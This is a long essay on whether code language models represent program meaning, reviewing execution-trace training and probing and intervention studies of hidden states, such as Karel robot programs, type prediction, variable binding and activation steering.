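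No one gave these models the ability to interpret the equals sign. They learned what they needed from how the data used it, which counts against Bender and Koller's condition that a developer must supply the ability to interpret tests. For each equation a = b, the researchers also included a = a, b = b and b = a. When they left out the equations between a sentence and itself, the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Programmers rarely have reason to assert that an expression equals itself, so ordinary unit tests may be less informative than these equations, although real code has many other regularities that could make up for this.

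Wu and colleagues also made a non-transparent version of the language, in which (¬T) in one part of a sentence turns certain other T's into F's. The simple probe's accuracy on the left-to-right model fell to 79.9 per cent, and the gap-filling model failed completely. This version is more relevant to code, because variables make programming languages non-transparent too. The results suggest that learning from equations is harder without transparency but still possible, at least for models that generate text from left to right, as most code models do.

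Wu and colleagues found no such ability when they tested GPT-2 and BERT, two models now long out of date, on English. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" can be true while "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, if she doesn't know that they are the same man. Probes on the two models classified simple pairs of this kind perfectly, but the researchers attributed this to the probes recognising verbs such as "wants". They then tested longer sentences, such as "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin". The change of name could fall under either verb, so the presence of "wants" was no longer enough to determine the answer. On these sentences, the probes did barely better than guessing (50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 for BERT).

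### Whether meaning needs a link to the world

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They argue that meaning comes largely from conceptual role, which is how a system's internal states relate to each other. If so, nobody can tell from a model's training data alone whether it has meanings, and researchers have to examine its internal states. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a review of the debate that people have many concepts that are not directly grounded in perception, such as justice, prime number and quark.

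Piantadosi and Hill's view is easier to accept for programming concepts than for concepts of physical objects such as coconuts. In Python, a function without a return statement returns None, None has no elements, and None counts as false in a condition. There is arguably nothing more to being None than being treated by Python in these ways and a few others. On their view, a model whose internal states stood in the corresponding relations would plausibly have the concept of None.

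One objection is that a concept's role includes more than its relations to other concepts. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that even inference-based accounts of meaning require some interaction with the world. A person who understands "cat" can apply the word to a cat in front of her and act on what others tell her about cats. For programs, the closest counterparts are receiving an actual input and having the code run. A model trained only on text has neither, but an interpreter (the software that runs Python programs) could provide both.

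Another reply to Bender and Koller is that words do need referents, but text can be enough to establish what they are. People's use of colour words reflects how colours resemble each other, so the relations between the words in text mirror the relations between the colours. A system with a camera could then match the two sets of relations to work out which word goes with which colour, without anyone labelling a colour for it.

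This kind of matching needs a structure that fits in only one way, which the logical language in Wu and colleagues' experiment lacks. If T means false, F means true, ∧ means "or" and ∨ means "and", every correct equation is still correct. A model could therefore complete every equation correctly without anything settling whether its internal state for T stood for truth or falsehood. Full programming languages are less symmetrical. For example, 0 and 1 can't be swapped, because only adding 0 leaves a number unchanged. Any remaining ambiguity wouldn't affect the Java test, which only requires the model to output the right text, but it would matter to anyone who wanted to say exactly what the model believed.

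*Agentic Large Language Models* also reports Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical, and a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers who responded thought a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. The early evidence from code was mixed. Austin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that their models had not learned much about the semantics of programs from reading them, and even further training on examples of execution produced poor results. *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned* (2023) concluded from tests in a restricted setting that pretrained code models learn semantics, not only which tokens are frequent or tend to occur together. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2023), Jin and Rinard looked for semantics in the hidden states of a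 small model. The high scores of current models at predicting outputs can't settle whether meaning can be learned from text alone, because developers no longer train these models only on text that people wrote.

### Training on what programs do

Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team built Code World Model, a model with 32 billion parameters, on the premise that learning to code requires learning what code does as well as what it looks like. As the team explains in *CWM* (2025), it ran Python functions on many inputs and recorded the local variables at each step. The resulting dataset covers more than 120 million functions. During training the model sees the source code and has to predict the record. For the three-line program with xs.sort(), placed inside a function, the record would contain roughly this:

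| Line about to run | Local variables at that point |
|---|---|
| `xs = [3, 1, 2]` | none |
| `ys = xs.sort()` | xs is [3, 1, 2] |
| `print(ys[0])` | xs is [1, 2, 3]; ys is None |

An entry for the error comes next. A model can't predict the third row well if it treats sort() as returning a list, no matter how often people make that mistake in their code.

An execution trace is still text, and Code World Model still learns by predicting tokens. But a trace records what happened when the interpreter ran the code, whereas a unit test records what a programmer expected to happen. Bender and Koller excluded inputs and outputs from their thought experiment, and they allow that a model could learn meaning from form that comes with grounding data. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to Code World Model, at least for the meaning of Python.

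Whether traces help a model to write programs is less clear. The survey *Beyond the Autoregressive Horizon* (2026) reports that experiments with and without such data show a direct improvement on later tasks, but it groups traces with data from agents working in executable environments. In the results that Chen and colleagues cite for a smaller version of the model, adding traces greatly improved output prediction but did not change the score for fixing real software.

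The agent data consists of 3 million records of another language model trying to repair software. Each record includes the model's file edits, the commands it ran, and the computer's responses. Meta's team kept the failed attempts because it wanted Code World Model to learn how computing environments respond. Code World Model learned only from other systems' actions until the last stage of training, reinforcement learning, when it wrote its own programs and was rewarded based on the results.

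Developers of other coding agents also use this kind of training, which brings a model closer to Merrill and colleagues' imaginary learner. In pretraining a model has only the assertions in its data, but when it submits programs to tests, it is in effect choosing its questions, and the answers depend on what its programs do. Each answer contains little information, though, because a failed test shows only that something went wrong somewhere, while a trace gives the value of ys at line 3.

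The term "code world model" is also used for systems in which a language model writes a program to simulate an environment and then uses that program to plan. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) discusses these systems together with Meta's model. Anyone can read the simulation program to find its assumptions. Meta's model is a neural network, so its makers have no such direct way to find out what it represents about Python.

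### What an interpreter can't distinguish

If contact with an interpreter grounds anything, it grounds content about how programs run. It is less obvious whether it also grounds content about what programs are for. Suppose a program adds 20 per cent tax to a variable called `price`. If someone renames the variable `age` throughout, the interpreter does the same calculation. The traces would differ only in the name, so the execution could not teach a model that prices are amounts of money or that people don't usually add tax to ages.

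An interpreter can also ground more than variables and their values. Bender and Koller allow that communicative intents can concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts and computer file systems. When an agent deletes a file and then lists the folder, the output depends on whether the file is gone. This links the agent's training data to files about as directly as to variables. Meta's Python traces don't provide that link, because the team left out global variables and external side effects, but its agent data can.

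Merrill and colleagues' framework best suits programs that run without user input, where the text alone determines everything the program does. Most useful software, however, responds to people who want something from it. Training on tests gives a model some indirect information about what they want. More than half of the agent records for Code World Model come from attempts to solve real problems reported on GitHub. Each report came with tests that failed before the repair and were supposed to pass after it, so the data connects what people said they wanted with what a program had to do. But a program can pass weak tests without doing what the user wanted. For example, if a user wants the smallest element of a list and the only test uses a list sorted in ascending order, a program that prints the first element will pass.

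A model may have to rely on text written by people for prices, patients and other things outside the computer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes Mandelkern and Linzen as arguing that this can be enough. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that has long used the name, and language models may inherit reference from the same community. If so, a code model can represent facts about prices because it was pretrained on human text, and an interpreter adds nothing to this ability. Otherwise, a model could correctly represent that a variable holds 24 after the tax calculation without representing anything about a price.

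## Information about a program's execution inside the model

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that a hidden state represents something. For the three-line program with `ys = xs.sort()`, a hidden state represents that ys is None if:

- the state carries information about whether ys is None;
- the model uses that information to produce its output;
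- the state can be wrong, so that it could also occur when ys is in fact a list.

Smoke carries information about fire, but *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) points out that it doesn't represent fire in any meaningful way. A fire produces smoke whether or not anyone uses the smoke, and smoke without fire is not a mistake. A state can hardly be a belief if it can't be false. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) shows what a mistake would be, using a small neural network that has to tell whether two inputs are the same. If part of the network takes its value for "same" when the inputs differ, it is natural to say that it misrepresents them, and this may help explain why the network gives the wrong answer.

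Probes test only whether information is present, which is a weaker condition for programs than it sounds. The three lines of code fully determine that ys is None, so a hidden state that merely preserved their text would contain this information even if the model had not computed what sort() returns. A sufficiently flexible probe could then compute it. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of the computation the model has done before the probe is applied, and most of the difficulty lies in separating the model's computation from the probe's.

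### Theories of content

Harding's conditions draw on older attempts to explain what gives a state its content. On an informational theory, a state's content is what it reliably covaries with, as when tree rings carry information about a tree's age. This makes error hard to explain. Suppose a hidden state usually occurs when ys is None but sometimes when ys is an empty list. The state then covaries best with "None or an empty list". On a simple informational theory that is its content, so the state is correct in both cases.

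Fred Dretske, who developed the best-known theory of this kind, tried to solve the problem by appealing to a learning period. On his account, a state's content is whatever it carried information about while the system was learning, so later occurrences of the state can be false. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) regards this step as the point where the account runs into difficulty. It is hard to say when an animal stops learning. A neural network's training has a definite end, but the network makes errors throughout, so its states may never have covaried perfectly with anything of interest.

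In a structural theory, a representation is like a map, in that relations between its parts match relations between the things represented. A robot that turns right four times faces its original direction again, so a model that represented the robot's direction might have four states arranged in a similar cycle. But a cycle has the same structure when reversed, so structure alone wouldn't determine which way around the cycle represents turning right.

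In a teleological theory, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it has that function because indicating that thing was useful in the past. A false representation is a kind of malfunction. In code models, training could give states their functions, as evolution does in animals. If training strengthened a hidden state because it helped to predict what happens when `ys` is `None`, its function might be to indicate that `ys` is `None`. But training rewards predicting text, so the function might instead be to indicate what people tend to write after `= xs.sort()`. Functions can also change. *Use and usability* (2026) mentions a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and is now used for reading, and notes that such reuse can blur the line between representing and misrepresenting. Further training of a code model could have the same effect.

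The theories can differ on what a state represents, but all of them involve some regular relation between the state and the world, which a probe can help to find.

### A robot on a grid

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, by Jin and Rinard, reports the most detailed search for such a relation in a model of code. It uses Karel, a teaching language for beginners in which programs steer a robot around a grid. The grids were eight squares by eight and contained obstacles and markers. The programs used five instructions: `move`, `turnRight`, `turnLeft`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. If an obstacle is in the way, `move` does nothing.

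Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 instructions and ran each one on five random starting grids. Each training text consisted of the five pairs of starting and final grids, written out square by square, followed by the program. The text omitted all the intermediate grids. The researchers trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch to predict the next token of these texts. Given five new pairs, the trained model wrote a program that produced all five final grids correctly in 92.4 per cent of 10,000 tests.

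The pairs resemble unit tests, so Jin and Rinard count this result as evidence against Bender and Koller's claim that a learner can interpret such tests only if a developer equips it to do so.

The model improved unevenly during training. For the first half, about 10 per cent of its programs were correct, and at one stage it produced nine pickMarker instructions for every request. In the next quarter its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25 per cent. The rest of the improvement came in the final quarter.

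At regular intervals during training, Jin and Rinard had the model write programs and saved its hidden state, averaged over all layers, as it produced each instruction. They also ran the program up to and including that instruction. They then trained probes to predict three features of the result from the hidden state: the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it was facing an obstacle. The overall score, which they call semantic content, is the geometric mean of the three accuracies:

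semantic content = (a_direction × a_position × a_obstacle)^(1/3)

The simplest probe was linear, so it could only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. The other two were small neural networks with one and two hidden layers. At the end of training, the three probes scored 63.2, 79.1 and 82.3 per cent.

During the second half of training, these scores rose together with the percentage of correct programs. A straight-line fit explained 90.4 per cent of the variation with the linear probe, 88.6 per cent with the one-layer probe and 82.1 per cent with the two-layer probe. This fits the idea that the model wrote better programs because it kept better track of the robot. But the measurements come from a single training run, and any two measures that improve during training will tend to rise together.

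The scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how accurate guessing would be. Only one of the five instructions can move the robot. If all five were equally common, a probe that always predicted "still at the start" would be right at least 80 per cent of the time after one instruction. The linear probe scored 85.0 per cent at that point. Direction is harder to guess because there are four possibilities. Over the first five instructions, the two-layer probe got the direction right 87 to 89 per cent of the time, and the linear probe only 47 to 52 per cent.

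Those first five instructions are also a check on memorisation, because the shortest training program had six. The training data never showed the final grid of a shorter program, so the model couldn't simply recall it. Recall does seem to have played some part, since the linear probe's accuracy on direction jumped from 51.5 to 59.9 per cent between the fifth instruction and the sixth. Accuracy on position mostly fell as programs got longer, as one would expect if the model follows the robot step by step and its errors accumulate.

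The hidden states carried some information about instructions that the model had not yet written. The two-layer probe predicted the robot's situation two instructions ahead with a score of 77.3 per cent, compared with 75.6 for a baseline that assumes nothing will change. Jin and Rinard suggest that the model encodes what it intends to say. The margin is small, and the baseline scored higher one instruction ahead, at 83.9 to the probe's 79.2. However, the baseline starts from the robot's true current situation, which the probe has to estimate.

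### The model's work and the probe's work

Jin and Rinard's results have a rival explanation, which they call the syntactic record hypothesis. The hidden states may contain only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and the probe, which is trained on the correct answers, may itself compute the robot's position from them.

To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and hidden states but changed what the instructions mean. In the "flip" version, turnRight and turnLeft swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, turnRight moves the robot forwards, move and putMarker turn it left, and turnLeft and pickMarker turn it right. They worked out where the robot would be under these new meanings and trained new probes to predict its position from the same hidden states.

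Take the program turnRight, move, turnRight, with the robot initially facing north and no obstacles nearby:

| After instruction | Real meanings | Flip meanings | Adversarial meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| turnRight | at start, facing east | at start, facing west | 1 north, facing north |
| move | 1 east, facing east | 1 west, facing west | 1 north, facing west |
| turnRight | 1 east, facing south | 1 west, facing south | 1 north and 1 west, facing west |

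If the hidden state holds only the list of instructions, a new probe should be able to learn the new meanings about as well as the original probe learned the real ones. But if it holds the result "1 east, facing south", the new probe has to recover the adversarial result from that, which may be impossible. For example, the program turnRight, move, turnLeft, turnLeft, turnLeft also ends 1 east, facing south with the real meanings, but it ends 1 north, facing south with the adversarial ones.

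The table gives the scores for the robot's current situation at the end of training. The drops are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

| Probe | Real meanings | Flip (drop) | Adversarial (drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 (5.9) | 53.1 (10.1) |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 (2.3) | 66.7 (12.4) |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 (1.7) | 76.1 (6.2) |

Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis because all six scores fell, as their interpretation requires. But the flip drops for the two stronger probes are very small. One reason is that, without obstacles, the flip result is a mirror image of the real one. Both example programs end 1 west, facing south, under the flip meanings. A probe that can recover the robot's real situation and starting direction can therefore easily work out the flipped situation. So a small drop is compatible both with a model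 that tracks the robot and with one that keeps little more than a syntactic record.

The adversarial meanings avoid this weakness, but they make the list of instructions harder to interpret, which could lower the scores even if the hidden states contained only that list. Under the original meanings, putMarker and pickMarker affect none of the three features, so a probe could ignore them. Under the adversarial meanings, every instruction affects the features, and four of the five turn the robot, compared with two originally.

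The final grids are a further complication because they come from running a program with the real meanings and are part of the model's input. Near the end of a program, they nearly reveal the robot's real position, which helps only the probes for the real meanings. Jin and Rinard also tested the probes with the final grids blanked out and ready-made programs fed to the model. The probes did best at reporting the robot's situation one instruction earlier. For that situation, the flip drops were 0.7 points for the linear probe, 0.3 for the one-layer probe and 0.1 for the two-layer probe, while the adversarial drops were 9.1, 15.1 and 4.8.

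With the grids blanked out, the case rests almost entirely on the adversarial meanings. For the linear probe, most of that drop came from direction, where the drop was 9 to 25 points over the first five instructions, compared with less than 5 for position. Direction is also the feature that the adversarial meanings make harder to follow. But with all three probes, the gap between the real and adversarial scores grew as the model learned to write correct programs, which a fixed difference in difficulty wouldn't obviously explain.

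This is decent evidence that the model's hidden states contain more than a record of the text, and that the extra information concerns what Karel's instructions actually do. But much of the two-layer probe's 82.3 per cent score on the real meanings could come from the probe's own computation rather than the model's, because the probe also scored 76.1 per cent on meanings the model was never trained on.

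The programs are also simple, with no loops, conditions or variables, and every instruction runs exactly once, in order. A model could do well by updating a position and a direction each time it wrote an instruction. That method would fail for a loop, in which one line may run many times, or for a condition that determines which of two lines runs.

### Types and connections in real programming languages

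The error in the three-line program is a matter of types. A value's type is the kind of thing it is, such as a whole number, a string or a list. Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, looked for information about types in Code Llama 7B and in SantaCoder, a code model with 1.1 billion parameters. In each of their test programs, the name of a function is incomplete:

```
def f_a(x):
    return x + 1
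def f_b(xs):
    return len(xs)
n = 30328
y = f_?(n)
```

The function has to be f_a, because n is a number and has no length. Gorgone and Carcassi trained linear probes on the hidden state at the gap to predict the type of the argument n, the type of the result y, and which function belongs there. They then subtracted the accuracy of a control probe trained on random labels from each probe's accuracy. The highest possible score is 87.5 points for the types, because there are eight of them, and 50 points for the function, because there are two to choose from.

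For Python without type annotations, like this example, the probes scored 84 points for Code Llama and 85 for SantaCoder on the type of the argument. They scored 44 and 40 on the type of the result, and only 12 and 4 on the choice of function. Probes trained on this kind of Python also worked fairly well on Java, scoring 47 and 73 on the argument's type, so what they detected was not specific to one language's syntax. Misleading variable names reduced the argument scores in Python from 84 to 61 for Code Llama and from 85 to 76 for SantaCoder.

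The argument's type is easy to find because the program sets n to 30328. The result's type is a better test because it depends on which function fits and what that function returns. But with only two functions to choose from, a probe could pick one at random, giving its return type, and be right at least half the time, or about 37.5 points above the control. Scores of 44 and 40 are not much better than that. In Java the probes scored 91 and 83 on the result's type, but Java programs declare the type of y just before the gap.

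In *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) looked for connections between tokens in the hidden states of older models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. One such connection is data flow, as in `ys = sorted(xs)`, where `ys` is computed from `xs`. They grouped pairs of hidden states into clusters and checked whether new pairs fell into the right one, rather than training a classifier. In the models' last layers, this method correctly identified 84 to 94 per cent of variable pairs connected by data flow, but only 57 to 71 per cent of unconnected pairs. It did worse still on some relations between keywords and variables, including the one that distinguishes `if x:` from `if x == y:`.

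Anand and colleagues conclude that the models can't properly follow which path a program takes, and they suggest that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. That seems much too strong. They also found that the larger models encoded these relations less well, even though they write better code. Either a model can write good code without encoding these relations well, or the larger models encode them in ways the method doesn't detect.

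Anand and colleagues also found that the method usually needed more clusters than there were kinds of relation, and they infer that the models don't encode the relations linearly. If so, linear probes will miss some of the encoded information. But a more flexible probe computes more of the answer itself, as Jin and Rinard's two-layer probe showed, so no level of flexibility avoids both problems.

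### The values of variables

The probes most relevant to whether a model represents that ys is None on line 3 are those for the values of variables in ordinary code. In *CODERL+*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used such probes to evaluate a new training method. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder, a 7-billion-parameter model, to write programs and to predict the final values of variables in its programs that ran but gave wrong answers. It scored 85.0 per cent at predicting outputs, compared with 66.0 per cent for a version trained only to write programs. Training on values also helped it write code, at least a little, with an average score of 63.7 compared with 60.9.

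Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the final value of each numerical variable from the hidden state at its last occurrence. In every layer, the probes made smaller errors on the model trained with values than on the other versions. The researchers take this as evidence that the new training ties the model's representations more closely to how code runs.

The comparison has several weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues describe no control for what the probe could learn by itself. Each version of the model read programs that it had written, so the probes were not tested on the same code. The training and test examples came from the same problems, so a probe could learn what values are typical for each problem. They describe feeding the program back into the model but don't mention including the program's input. If the input was missing, no hidden state could determine a value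 that depends on it.

A more careful study gives a less encouraging result. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, mostly studied whether models keep track of pairings stated in the prompt, such as which task belongs to which person. To test values that a program computes, they also ran real Python solutions to programming problems, recorded a variable's final value, and trained probes to find it in the hidden states of four code models. The models themselves predicted the value correctly in 70 to 75 per cent of cases. The other cases are the important ones, because a successful probe there would show that the hidden state carries the right value even though the model gives a wrong one.

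The study gives no clear evidence that the hidden states carried the computed value. For three of the four models, the probes did 2.8 to 3.7 times as well as guessing among the ten possible values, which would be right 10 per cent of the time. But many of the values were visible in the prompt, and a probe that could only tell which values were present, and guessed among them, would be right about 31 per cent of the time. The probes scored 0.9 to 1.2 times this stricter baseline, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for each of the four models included it. The probes did pick the computed value more often than the most recent one (25 against 12 per cent), which is a slight sign that the hidden states carried the computed value.

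Two further tests show that a probe can easily pick up information stated in the prompt instead of what the program does. In one, a text describes what is in some boxes and then how the contents change. Probes recovered the initial contents with 54 to 87 per cent accuracy, but the later contents with at most 29 per cent. In the other, which used functions from CRUXEval, probes of the hidden state at the answer's position recovered the function's input at 12.7 to 16.0 times the chance rate, but its output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times. A similar probe for the three-line program might indicate that xs is still [3, 1, 2] after line 2. The CRUXEval test can't establish that the information is absent, though, because the models made only 7 to 12 errors each and the researchers had planned on at least 40.

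Probes clearly succeeded in one test, in which six models had to follow a variable through Python programs whose text did not contain the answer. When the models gave a wrong value, probes still found the right one at 5.8 to 9.3 times the stricter baseline. This is the best evidence so far that larger models carry information about program state that is not simply copied from the prompt.

It doesn't follow that the models had the right answer inside them and failed to output it. A model's output shows only which answer got the highest score. Ravulapalli and Chadha describe a case with two possible answers, A and B. A always scores 0, while B scores −1 when it is correct and −2 when it isn't. The model always outputs A, but you can tell from B's score which answer is right. In the Python test, the right value was the models' second choice in 29 to 41 per cent of cases, and the probes never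 did better than the models' own scores.

Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that a decisive test would need values that don't appear in the prompt, enough errors to analyse, and a comparison with the model's scores for each answer. The three-line program meets the first requirement because the word None doesn't appear in it.

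## Whether the model uses that information

A probe can succeed on information that plays no part in what the model does. Suppose, unrealistically, that the hidden state for `ys` on line 3 contained only two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and that the later layers computed a score for "this line will crash" as

score = 3h₁ + 0h₂

If h₂ were 1 whenever `ys` is `None` and 0 otherwise, a probe could use it to tell perfectly whether `ys` is `None`. But the model would not be using h₂, because changing h₂ would not change the score. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and much of the information in them may be a by-product of other computations.

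The probing studies don't establish whether the model uses the information. Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of Karel's instructions but did not alter the model's hidden states as it ran. Gorgone and Carcassi acknowledge that their probes can't show that type information has a causal role.

Interventions can test whether the model uses the information. In the example, changing h₁ would have an effect, but changing h₂ would not. With real models, researchers often run the model on two programs that differ in one respect, save a hidden state from the second run, and insert it at the same place in the first. If the model now gives the answer that suits the second program, that is evidence that the inserted state carried information the model uses. But an unchanged answer may mean that the model has a copy of the information elsewhere, and a changed answer may mean only that the insertion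 disrupted the model. Researchers therefore compare the effect with that of random or unrelated changes.

### Following a chain of assignments

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a small transformer on programs that consist only of assignments. Each of 16 lines gives a variable either a digit or the value of an earlier variable, and a final line asks for the value of one variable. A shortened example:

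```
k = 2
d = k
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The model has to continue with 8. To do so, it must follow the chain from z to q to b to 8 and ignore k and d. The programs had chains of one to four such steps, and the trained model was right on more than 99.9 per cent of the test programs.

For each program, the researchers made a copy with a different digit at the start of the chain, such as b = 3. They ran the model on the copy and inserted its hidden states, one token and one layer at a time, into the run on the original. The insertions that pushed the model towards answering 3 show roughly where the value is at each stage:

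1. It starts at the token 8 in `b = 8`.
2. Around layers 6 and 7, attention copies it to the token b in `q = b`.
3. Around layers 7 and 8, attention copies it to the token q in `z = q`.
4. By layer 10, it has reached the z in the query.
5. In the last layer, attention copies it to the colon, where the model produces its answer.

For chains of four steps, the researchers could trace the process only partway, so this account is incomplete. They also found a shortcut left over from earlier in training, when the model scored about 56 per cent mainly by giving the digit on the first or second line. If the answer is on the first line, the trained model often still copies it directly to the colon in an early layer. This shortcut fails on programs much shorter or longer than those in training. When the answer is further down, the model handles chains of up to 13 steps well.

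In a further experiment, the researchers swapped only part of each hidden state. They compressed the states from 512 numbers to 256, then picked the 10 that best predicted the digit and the 26 that best predicted the variable's name. Swapping just the 10 changed the answer as intended in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping just the 26 did so in 87.08 per cent.

Linear probes did much worse on the same model. At the end of each line, they recovered every variable's value at once in at most 8.90 per cent of cases. Wu, Geiger and Millière suggest that the model tracks only the assignments it needs. But the model reads from left to right, so at `q = b` it can't determine which variable the query will name. It may instead leave each value at the line that assigned it, without keeping a running summary. Either way, a probe's failure at one place doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

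The swaps are strong evidence that the model uses the information in these states. They also produce a kind of error, because the experimenters insert a state that carries 3 when the program sets b to 8, and the model answers wrongly as a result. The model makes few mistakes of its own on programs like those in training, and the study does not trace those mistakes to wrong values in these states.

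### Repairing a wrong type

Python lets programmers state a variable's type, as in `s: str` for a string. Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, removed one such annotation from real programs and had StarCoderBase, a code model with versions of 1 and 7 billion parameters, fill it in:

```
def palindrome(s: ____):
    return s[::-1] == s
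```

The researchers took programs whose types the model had predicted correctly, then renamed variables, renamed types and removed other type annotations until the model got the type wrong. These changes don't affect how the programs run. In one case, renaming `config` to `__tmp0` made the model predict `Repository`, a type it had invented, instead of `dict`.

They then computed a steering vector for each layer. It is the average difference between the hidden states at the gap for the original programs (x⁺) and for the changed ones (x⁻):

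t = (1/N) Σ [A(xᵢ⁺) − A(xᵢ⁻)]

Here A(x) is the hidden state for program x, and N is the number of pairs. They added these vectors at five adjacent layers while the model worked on other changed programs that it had got wrong. The table gives the percentage of Python cases that became correct.

| Change to the program | 1B, steering | 1B, random vector | 7B, steering | 7B, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
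| Types renamed | 90 | 10 | 84 | 7 |
| Annotations removed | 48 | 20 | 49 | 11 |
| Variables renamed | 24 | 17 | 20 | 11 |
| All of these | 36 | 16 | 50 | 10 |

Random vectors repaired some predictions too, perhaps because any disturbance can trigger a backup mechanism in the model. The steering vectors did much better than random ones for renamed types, but only 7 to 9 points better for renamed variables. That is disappointing, because renaming variables bears most directly on whether the model infers types from what the code does or from variable names.

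The vector can't directly correct a false representation of the type. It is an average over many types, with no type allowed more than 25 times in a dataset, so it contains no information that `config` in particular is a dict. Lucchetti and Guha accept that it doesn't stand for any specific type. They think it activates a general mechanism for predicting types that the changes had failed to trigger. Vectors computed from TypeScript programs repaired 85 per cent of the Python cases with renamed types in the smaller model, which fits this view. In a later version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2025) report that their results hold for five models.

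If this is right, the model could already work out the correct type from the program but failed to do so. The experiment therefore gives evidence of a mechanism, but not of a state that represents `config` as a dict or misrepresents it as something else. One could test for such a state by taking a hidden state from a program in which a variable is a list, inserting it where the variable is a string, and checking whether the model predicts list.

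### A feature for faulty code

Judgements about correctness are harder to isolate than values or types. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a unit, or feature, in Claude 3 Sonnet that became known as "code error". If the label is right, raising the feature on correct code should make the model treat the code as broken, and suppressing it on faulty code should make the model continue as if the code worked.

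Effects like these would show that the model uses the feature, but they wouldn't fully establish what the feature stands for. A reader's comment on *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the possibility that the label fits only when the feature is very active, and that the feature does something else at lower levels. In that case, removing it would also damage abilities unrelated to errors. A later study of similar features, *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), gives another reason for caution, because steering a model towards correct code fixed 4.04 per cent of its wrong programs but broke 14.66 per cent of its correct ones.

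### What a probe can recover and what the model can use

A hidden state might also contain the right answer in a form that a probe can read but the model's later layers can't yet use. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, looked for this gap with short Python programs whose answer is a single digit. One of them, slightly simplified and with the variables renamed, is:

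```
m = 3
n = 4
m, n = n, m + 1
m, n = n, m + 1
m, n = n, m + 1
m, n = n, m + 1
# The value of m is "
```

The values of m and n go from 3 and 4 to 4 and 4, then 4 and 5, 5 and 5, and finally 5 and 6. The answer is 5, which doesn't appear in the program.

The researchers applied two tests to the hidden state at the end of the prompt, layer by layer. The first was a linear probe. In the second, they inserted the hidden state into a prompt that contained only the last line, so that the inserted state was the only source of information about the program, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. They call the answer "available" from the first layer at which the probe gets it right, "ready" from the first layer at which both tests do, and "brewing" in between.

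In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the answer brewed for 10.7 layers on average. Across the 16 models tested, the average ranged from 24 to 42 per cent of the model's depth. By definition, the gap is never negative, and it looks longer when the probe is right by chance at an early layer. But the average stayed at around 10 layers when the researchers required two or three correct layers in a row.

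They sorted the programs by whether the answer became ready and what happened afterwards. The table gives percentages for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, leaving out the few programs for which the probe never found the answer.

| Type of program | Ready, output right | Ready, output wrong | Never ready, settles on a wrong digit | Never ready, no clear candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a value along | 70.8 | 13.8 | 5.4 | 9.9 |
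| Arithmetic | 26.2 | 35.6 | 11.5 | 26.7 |
| Conditions | 59.2 | 22.7 | 10.1 | 8.0 |
| Function calls | 27.7 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 39.6 |
| Loops | 35.5 | 31.1 | 9.5 | 23.8 |
| Loops written out line by line | 28.0 | 26.7 | 10.4 | 34.9 |

The model can fail on programs in different ways. When it failed on arithmetic, it most often had the answer in a usable form and then lost it, whereas with function calls the answer most often never reached that form.

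The model may still use an answer that never becomes ready, because in normal operation the later layers can also use the hidden states for the program itself, which the second test removes. Among 8,255 such cases, the model gave the right digit 17.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing.

Interventions gave more direct evidence. For programs whose answer had been ready but came out wrong, the researchers took the hidden state from the layer where it first became ready and mixed it into a later one:

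new state = 0.7 × later state + 0.3 × earlier state

Doing this two layers further on corrected 47.8 per cent of the wrong answers on average. It also made between 4 and 40 per cent of the right answers wrong, depending on the type of program, so some of the corrections may be accidental. For programs in which the answer was never ready and no candidate emerged, the researchers took the state from the layer where the probe first succeeded and mixed it in near the end. This corrected 22 to 38 per cent of the wrong answers and made at most 16 per cent of the right ones wrong.

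These corrections are better evidence of unused information than a successful probe is, because the model itself produces the right answer once the earlier state reaches its later layers. They also partly answer Ravulapalli and Chadha's worry that a probe might succeed even when the model has no unexpressed answer. But most cases where no candidate emerged stayed wrong, so many failures probably involve more than information arriving in the wrong place.

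### States the model would not enter by itself

Any intervention may create a hidden state that the model would never produce on its own. The result would then show how the model reacts to an abnormal state, not how it usually works.

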